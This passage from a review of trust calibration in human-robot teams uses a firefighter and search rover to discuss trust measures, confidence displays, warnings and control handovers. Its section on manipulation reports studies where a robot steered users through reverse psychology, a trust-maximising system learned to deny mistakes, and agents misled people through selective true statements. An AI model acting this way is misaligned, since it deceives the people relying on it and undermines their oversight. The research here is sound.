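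A crew that first encounters a robot at the scene has no time to write such rules. Webb and Hunt suggest that each field, such as defence or the emergency services, could standardise its approach. A firefighter could then know what "unconfirmed" means on a robot she has never used.

### Measuring trust under mission conditions

Even a well-trained crew's trust can drift during a mission, and a commander or computer must be able to detect the change to respond to it. Factors other than trust also affect every available measure.

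| Measure | What it records | What else can change it | Practicality on a mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questionnaire** | Trust as the person reports it | Memory, wording, how the mission ended | Before and after only |
| **Quick rating** | Reported trust at that moment | Being too busy to update it | Possible in quieter moments |
| **Reliance and overrides** | What the person does with the robot's advice | Workload, time pressure, lack of alternatives | Easy, from the robot's log |
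| **Gaze** | Where the person looks, and for how long | Workload, danger, a distracting display | Needs a camera or special glasses |
| **Heart rate and sweat** | Bodily arousal | Fear, heat, physical effort | Wearable, but hard to interpret |
| **Brain signals** | Electrical activity or blood oxygen in the brain | Mental effort, movement | Needs a sensor cap |

Webb and Hunt recommend a questionnaire before the mission but reject pop-up questions during it because crews would not welcome them. Questionnaires have problems even in calm conditions because people interpret the same words differently. According to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, many questionnaires also mix questions about trust as an attitude with questions about what a person intends to do.

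Reliance is easier to record than trust, but a firefighter who is short of air may rely on a rover she doesn't trust. Overriding the rover doesn't necessarily show distrust either, as she may do so because she heard a voice behind a door.

Gaze can mislead in a similar way. Webb and Hunt cite research suggesting that people may look at something for longer either when they feel secure or when they feel uncertain. They also cite an experiment in which people's gaze fixations increased after a robot violated their trust. A long look at the rover could therefore indicate comfort or suspicion.

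Heart rate has an even more basic problem in a fire, because a firefighter's heart will race when a ceiling falls even if she trusts her rover completely. Webb and Hunt propose heart rate both as a possible sign of trust and as a way to detect danger in the surroundings. *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators* (2026) estimates workload from sweat, blinking and facial temperature, and trust from task performance and body signals. If both estimates change when a task gets harder, that may be partly because their measurements overlap.

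### When body sensors stop helping

The UK Atomic Energy Authority's *Control Degradation Outperforms Physiological Measures in Indicating Workload Levels During Robotic Teleoperation* gives some reason to doubt body sensors as a measure of workload during demanding tasks. Thirty-five people operated a robot remotely while researchers varied their mental and physical workload. The researchers recorded brain oxygenation, sweat, heart rate, the participants' own ratings, their performance and the robot's movements. Worse control of the robot seemed to be the most robust sign of a higher workload. Most of the bodily differences between levels of mental workload were no longer significant when the task was already demanding.

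The body sensors were therefore least informative in the conditions closest to a difficult mission. A robot's movements are also easy to monitor, because its computer already records them. Monitoring them could reveal, for example, unnecessary movements like those that trainees made in the German nuclear exercise.

But the Authority's experiment measured workload, not trust, and a firefighter who distrusts her rover may take over and steer it smoothly. Her steering can still help explain her other behaviour. If she stops checking rooms as her steering gets worse, she is probably overloaded. Greater trust becomes a more likely explanation if she stops checking rooms while still steering well.

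*A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces* (2026) cites earlier reviews that also found performance and self-reported workload to be more reliable than bodily measures. Body sensors may be more useful for testing equipment before a mission. *Feedback modalities in human-cobot collaboration* found that some forms of robot guidance improved performance but increased signs of bodily strain. It recommends measuring heart-rate variability in pilot tests and early use rather than monitoring industrial workers continuously.

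### How well can a computer estimate trust?

The most thorough recent attempt to measure trust combines many measures, because each is ambiguous alone. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) had 12 people use an automated system to look for troop movements in simulated satellite data. The system was right 67 per cent of the time in some sessions and 84 per cent in others. Participants rated their trust every 45 seconds while sensors recorded their heart activity, breathing, sweat, eye movements and two kinds of brain signal. The researchers also used background information and behaviour, such as how often people reviewed the system's classifications.

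The resulting model accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation in trust on trials it had not used. Its typical error was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model had already used other trials from the same people, so the result doesn't show that it would work for a new operator. Its typical error was largest, at 0.21, for a participant whose trust changed sharply, and sharp changes are what a commander would most want to detect.

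Estimates of trust from brain signals alone are less accurate. In *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*, Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues (2026) used caps to record the brain's electrical activity during a similar satellite task. Across ten participants, their model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.60 with reported trust, compared with 0.49 for a simpler model that also followed changes over time. A correlation of 0.60 accounts for about 36 per cent of the variation in reported trust. The new model's average error was not significantly smaller than the simpler model's.

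These models learn from people's ratings of their own trust, so they can inherit mistakes in those ratings. *PPTP* (2025) collected a rating each time someone working with a robot placed a block, and assumed that trust stayed constant between ratings. If a near-collision lowered someone's trust during that time, some of the training data would be mislabeled. Even a model that perfectly predicted people's ratings could not show whether the robot deserved their trust.

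### A trust rating during a simulated search

Asking people directly may still be practical if they can answer with one keystroke. Hartzler and colleagues tested such a rating with 28 people who searched for tornado survivors using simulated drones and then delivered supplies. Eleven had served in the armed forces, and five had experience as drone pilots or sensor operators. Each person completed four missions, two with four drones and two with eight.

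A system suggested routes, and their quality alternated between good and poor every three minutes. Participants could accept or reject a suggestion with or without reading it first. They rated their trust from 1 to 5 and could change the rating at any time by pressing a key. A flashing prompt reminded them to update it about every 30 seconds.

The rating matched behaviour to some extent, since people who reported higher trust accepted more suggestions without reading them. However, this happened only 23 times in 841 sets of suggestions, because people read 81 per cent of the sets before deciding. After reading them, they accepted good suggestions significantly more often than poor ones.

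Doubling the number of drones and enlarging the search area did not significantly change the trust ratings, although people found fewer survivors. This is encouraging, because a useful trust measure shouldn't change just because the operator is busy. But Hartzler and colleagues suspect that even the eight-drone missions were not demanding enough, since people still had time to check most suggestions.

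The ratings had no meaningful correlation with how well people performed. They could still be useful, because people who check nearly everything can do well whether or not they trust the system. A more practical problem is that participants too often ignored the prompts until a researcher spoke to them. If people ignore a flashing message in a quiet room, a firefighter crawling through smoke is unlikely to answer it. The researchers suggest using a simpler choice between trust and no trust in the field.

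### Robots that state their confidence

Measuring an operator's trust is useful only if someone can then help her correct it. A robot could help by reporting how likely it is to succeed. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) calls such reports "machine self-confidence". In its simulated delivery task, supervisors who received them trusted the robot slightly more than those who did not. The researchers consider the small increase a sign of reasonable calibration, because the robot's task was too difficult to justify a large one.

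A confidence score can also change what people accept without improving their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people were more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations when it displayed high confidence. Their decisions did not improve, because they also struggled with the cases in which the system had low confidence. A rover that reports "40 per cent sure" in thick smoke helps only if the firefighter has a better way to search the room. The paper also describes research in which people accepted fewer answers when the wording was hedged but were no more accurate.

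The confidence score may be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that software agents' stated confidence is often poorly calibrated and may mislead people. It proposes testing whether people judge an agent better when they see its measured reliability. For a rover, that could mean showing "found 14 of 20 people in smoke like this" instead of "95 per cent sure".

*From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability* (Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh, 2026) describes a way to update such a record as evidence arrives. A source's estimated reliability is α/(α + β + γ), where α is the amount of evidence that supports its reports, β the amount that contradicts them and γ the amount that remains ambiguous. If crews confirm 14 of a rover's reports, contradict two and can't settle four, the estimate is 70 per cent. Leaving out the ambiguous reports would raise it to 88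 per cent.

Users can set how quickly this estimate changes and how much history it requires. A cautious setting may suit a new sensor, but two firefighters with different settings could then see different reliability estimates for the same rover. In an earlier simulated search-and-rescue study, people who chose more trusting settings had higher trust scores and made faster decisions. Faster decisions help only if they are correct, and these people may have decided faster anyway, whatever the setting.

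### When more information becomes a burden

Wilchek and colleagues want to display reliability where a rescuer is already looking, for example as a coloured border in a headset. They point to military research in which adding information to headset displays overwhelmed users and reduced their situation awareness. They haven't yet established which colours, symbols or sounds work best. In their earlier study, people received trust assessments mainly as speech or text.

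Designers can reduce the burden on operators by displaying only information that might change a decision. If a firefighter needs three seconds to read a rover's confidence score for each of 20 rooms, she will spend a minute on the scores. If her tablet flags only the four doubtful rooms, she will spend 12 seconds. However, the tablet won't flag a room if the rover's assessment is wrong but has a high confidence score.

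Extra advice can also fail to help without doing obvious harm. Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues, in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, tested an assistant for wildfire drones at NASA. Ten certified drone pilots each supervised four simulated drones as a battery drained too fast or visibility worsened. The assistant displayed a mission risk score from 0 to 100 and recommended a response when the score reached 50. The assistant had no significant effect on performance, workload, situation awareness or trust, although the pilots showed signs of preferring to have it.

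The pilots had little room to benefit from the assistant, because they reported low workload and rated their trust above 4 out of 5 both with and without it. With only ten pilots, the test could also have missed a moderate effect. In the spacecraft diagnosis experiment, detailed explanations improved performance most when the diagnosis was uncertain, so advice may be more valuable when people are struggling with the problem itself.

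### Speech or lights in an emergency room

The best way to deliver a message depends partly on which of the operator's senses are busy. *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments* tested this at a two-day medical training event with 115 participants, including doctors and nurses. Teams of nine or ten tried to resuscitate a mannequin representing a 12-month-old boy in cardiac arrest, while an actor playing a relative interrupted them with questions. They fetched supplies from a crash cart, a trolley with drawers of emergency equipment.

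Some teams had an ordinary cart, while others had a robotic cart that either told them which drawer held an item or flashed a light on the drawer. A physician assistant secretly controlled the robotic cart with a tablet. After 15 minutes, the researchers asked participants to rate their workload.

People with the talking cart reported less effort than people with the flashing cart or the ordinary one, and less mental demand than people with the flashing cart. Speech may have helped because people could listen while keeping their eyes and hands on the patient, whereas a light works only if someone looks at it.

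The evidence for this advantage is fairly weak. Only 45 of the 115 participants returned the workload survey, and just 11 of those had used the flashing cart. The main test, which compared all the workload ratings together, was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Each type of cart had only four teams, so one chaotic session could have affected several answers. The researchers also didn't measure whether speech helped people find supplies faster, or whether it changed their trust in the cart.

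Thai firefighters had nearly the opposite experience with drones, whose lights gave them less trouble than audio messages. They may already have had too much to listen to, and could see a drone's lights without searching. A crew should therefore test messages in the noise and smoke it works in, while wearing its protective equipment.

### Warnings meant to lower trust

A robot that can no longer do its job well should discourage people from relying on it. Webb and Hunt call this "trust dampening" and give the example of a timely warning that a task may exceed the robot's abilities. Such warnings can work quickly. Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette (2021), in *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect*, tested them in a ten-round online search-and-rescue game. In each round, participants decided whether to use a robot's map, then saw how many points it would win or lose them.

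In one version, the robot won points in every round, but after the third it warned that it would not be able to identify targets accurately. The number of participants using its map fell from 23 to 13. In another version, the robot lost points in every round but apologised and promised to do better, and the number rose from 10 to 18. Both messages made decisions worse, because the warning led some people to discard a useful map and the apology led others to accept a harmful one.

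After about two rounds, participants began to ignore the messages. This is reassuring in a game, where they soon saw the score, but a fire crew may not discover for hours that a rover's warning was false. The researchers call the results preliminary. The experiment shows that a warning can lower trust, but not that it will make trust more accurate. To do that, a warning has to be true and specific, such as "this camera misses three people in ten in smoke this thick".

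### Good enough trust

People can use a robot well even if their trust doesn't exactly match its reliability. Webb and Hunt aim for "good enough" trust, meaning trust that is sufficient for the task. They call their approach "satisficing", which means settling on an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best.

Their loop for use during a mission begins by estimating each person's trust in the robot. A computer could combine several clues in a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of linked probabilities that it updates as evidence arrives. Suppose it starts with a 70 per cent chance that the firefighter trusts the rover enough. She then overrides the rover twice in a minute, which she would do 20 per cent of the time if her trust were sufficient and 60 per cent if it were not. The chance that her trust is sufficient falls to 44 per cent (0.14 / (0.14 + 0.18)).

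The computer then detects that her heart is racing. In a fire, this might happen 80 per cent of the time when her trust is sufficient and 90 per cent of the time when it isn't, so the estimated chance that her trust is sufficient falls only slightly further, to 41 per cent. A poor sensor does little harm to the estimates of such a model if the designers know how unreliable the sensor is.

The next step is to estimate how much trust the task requires. This can rise during a mission, for example when a search becomes more urgent or involves a moral choice. If the person's trust in the robot doesn't match what the task requires, someone has to close the gap. Webb and Hunt allow the robot, a teammate or a remote commander to raise trust, lower it, or give a person more control so that the task requires less trust, after which the cycle starts again.

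That choice has to depend on the rover's real ability, since the loop could otherwise make a poor robot more popular. In the following case, the captain has set the minimum detection rate the rover needs to search a room alone. The firefighter's trust is the detection rate she expects from the rover.

| Moment | Rate the task needs | Rover's actual rate | Rate she expects | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
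| **Downstairs, light smoke, probably empty** | 80% | 97% | 90% | Do nothing |
| **Downstairs, after the radio link fails and returns** | 80% | 97% | 70% | Raise her trust |
| **Upstairs, thick smoke, probably empty** | 80% | 70% | 90% | Lower her trust, then have her check the rooms |
| **Upstairs, after a neighbour reports a missing child** | 95% | 70% | 70% | Have a person search |

At first, the firefighter slightly underestimates the rover, but she would make the same decision if she knew its exact detection rate. Correcting her would only distract her. After the radio failure, she starts opening doors she doesn't need to open. Her tablet could then show that only the link had failed, along with the rover's record in light smoke.

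Upstairs, the firefighter's trust is too high for the conditions, so she needs a warning. The warning alone isn't enough, because the rover also falls short of the 80 per cent the task needs. When the neighbour mentions the child, her trust is accurate but lower than the task requires. A system designed only to close that gap might reassure her, which could kill the child. The right response is to give the search to a person, as long as a person can search better in that smoke.

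### Shifting control

Variable autonomy lets a team respond in this way while still using the robot. The firefighter might take over only the decision about whether a room is clear, while the rover keeps driving and mapping. Webb and Hunt expect some morally difficult decisions to require more trust than a robot can or should earn, so a person would have to make them no matter how well the robot performs.

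Chiou and colleagues tested a simpler version, in which driving could switch between the person and the robot. Ten people decided when to switch. For another ten, the robot's software could also switch control. The software calculated how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal and compared this with its actual speed. If the difference suggested that the current driver was doing badly, the software could give control to the other.

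Participants drove a robot to a victim and back five times. In each trial, artificial noise disrupted the robot's sensors for 30 seconds, which gave participants a reason to take over. For another 30 seconds, they had to compare pictures of rotated objects, which gave them a reason to let the robot drive. Participants' trust in the robot and understanding of it grew over the trials, especially among those whose software could also switch control.

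The higher trust was not necessarily more accurate. The trials were identical, so people may just have become better at the task. The switching method also detects only poor driving, so a rover that drove smoothly past an unconscious person would appear to be performing perfectly. To decide when a person should take over the search itself, the software would need a different warning sign, such as smoke thicker than any in which the crew had tested the rover.

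### Reviewing the mission

After a mission, the crew can find out things that nobody knew at the time. Webb and Hunt suggest comparing the robot's records with interviews and with the rules agreed beforehand. The comparison could help show whether a technical fault caused a problem, someone acted outside their role, or the rules were inadequate.

The review should include decisions that turned out well. If the firefighter opened 12 doors that the rover had correctly marked clear, the crew can learn that she trusted it too little in those conditions. Without a review, she might remember only that checking did no harm. The crew should also record each case where someone was later found in a room the rover had marked clear.

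Webb and Hunt also propose simulating what would have happened if the team had acted differently, for example by warning the firefighter two minutes earlier. The simulation would have to predict how she would have responded, which is one of the things researchers understand least. A fire service could get better evidence by comparing similar training exercises with and without the earlier warning.

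### Unreliable estimates and manipulation

Nobody has tested Webb and Hunt's full loop on a real mission. They present it as an outline and say that its trust measures, including movement synchrony, need more evidence. In *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 studies of computer models of trust and noted that robots seldom use them to adapt during an interaction, though researchers have started to try.

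A crew can adopt these measures gradually. It can train with failures, agree on rules and hold reviews without anyone wearing a sensor. But testing each part separately can't show whether the whole loop works, because one part may interfere with another. For instance, a prompt that measures trust accurately might distract an operator from the warning meant to correct that trust.

Errors in the trust estimate could make the loop intervene when nothing is wrong. Suppose the firefighter's true trust is 0.70, the loop intervenes when its estimate falls below 0.60, and the estimate's typical error is 0.13, as in Rindfuss and colleagues' model. If the errors follow a normal curve, 22 per cent of readings will trigger a false alarm. With a reading every 45 seconds, that makes about six false alarms in 20 minutes.

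Averaging four readings would cut the rate to about 6 per cent if their errors were independent. But collecting them would take three minutes, and averaging would not correct a sensor that consistently misreads one person. In a more cautious design, a low reading would prompt a harmless action, such as showing the rover's record when the firefighter next looks at her tablet. A person or an agreed rule would decide larger changes, such as a transfer of control.

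A robot that manages its user's trust might also manipulate it. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, found this in a simulation where the robot assumed that distrustful people would do the opposite of what it recommended. The robot could then steer people toward an action by lowering their trust and recommending the opposite. Adding a reward for gaining trust prevented this with little loss in the team's performance, but that reward also gives the robot an incentive to seek more trust than it deserves.

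Webb and Hunt suggest choosing among ways to influence trust partly by how well they have worked in experiments. A system that chooses this way should judge success by whether people's trust moved closer to the robot's real ability. If it judged success by the level of trust, it could learn to deny its mistakes, because denying a mistake was the best way to keep trust high in Mangalindan and colleagues' hospital simulation.

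True statements can also mislead. For example, a rover could tell a firefighter standing in thick smoke that it found 97 per cent of people in light smoke. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an agent can change people's decisions by choosing which true facts to disclose. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) suggests that influence may be acceptable if it is open, serves the person's own goals and leaves them free to refuse. By that standard, the rover should give its record for the current conditions and explain why the message appeared. It should also log every such message so that the crew can look for misleading ones in its review.

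### When control returns too suddenly

Giving control to a person can be dangerous if she has lost track of what the robot is doing. Dulchinos and colleagues describe "brittle" failures, in which automation works normally until it meets conditions its designers didn't plan for, then fails abruptly. The operator may have been paying little attention because the automation had worked so well. She then has to understand an unfamiliar situation and solve a problem the automation couldn't.

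In the experiment by Chiou and colleagues, operators got three signals whenever control changed: an aircraft autopilot alarm, a spoken message and a notice on the screen. The change was therefore hard to miss, but operators couldn't tell from the signals what had gone wrong. They had also just practised switching and knew that problems would occur, so they were better prepared than someone who has watched a rover work perfectly for an hour.

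If a rover is moving at half a metre a second and its operator needs ten seconds to understand the situation, it will travel five metres before she can steer it sensibly. The rover could stop before handing over control, but stopping might block the only way out. The crew's rules should therefore name a safe action for each stage of the mission, such as backing out of a doorway before stopping.

An earlier handover would give the operator more time. The rover could warn her when the smoke starts to thicken instead of waiting until its camera is useless. It could also ask her to decide about one room while it continues to drive, so she has less to take in at once. But frequent requests would interrupt her, and she might start approving them without looking. Crews would have to find the right frequency in training, with the smoke, noise and competing tasks they expect on a mission.
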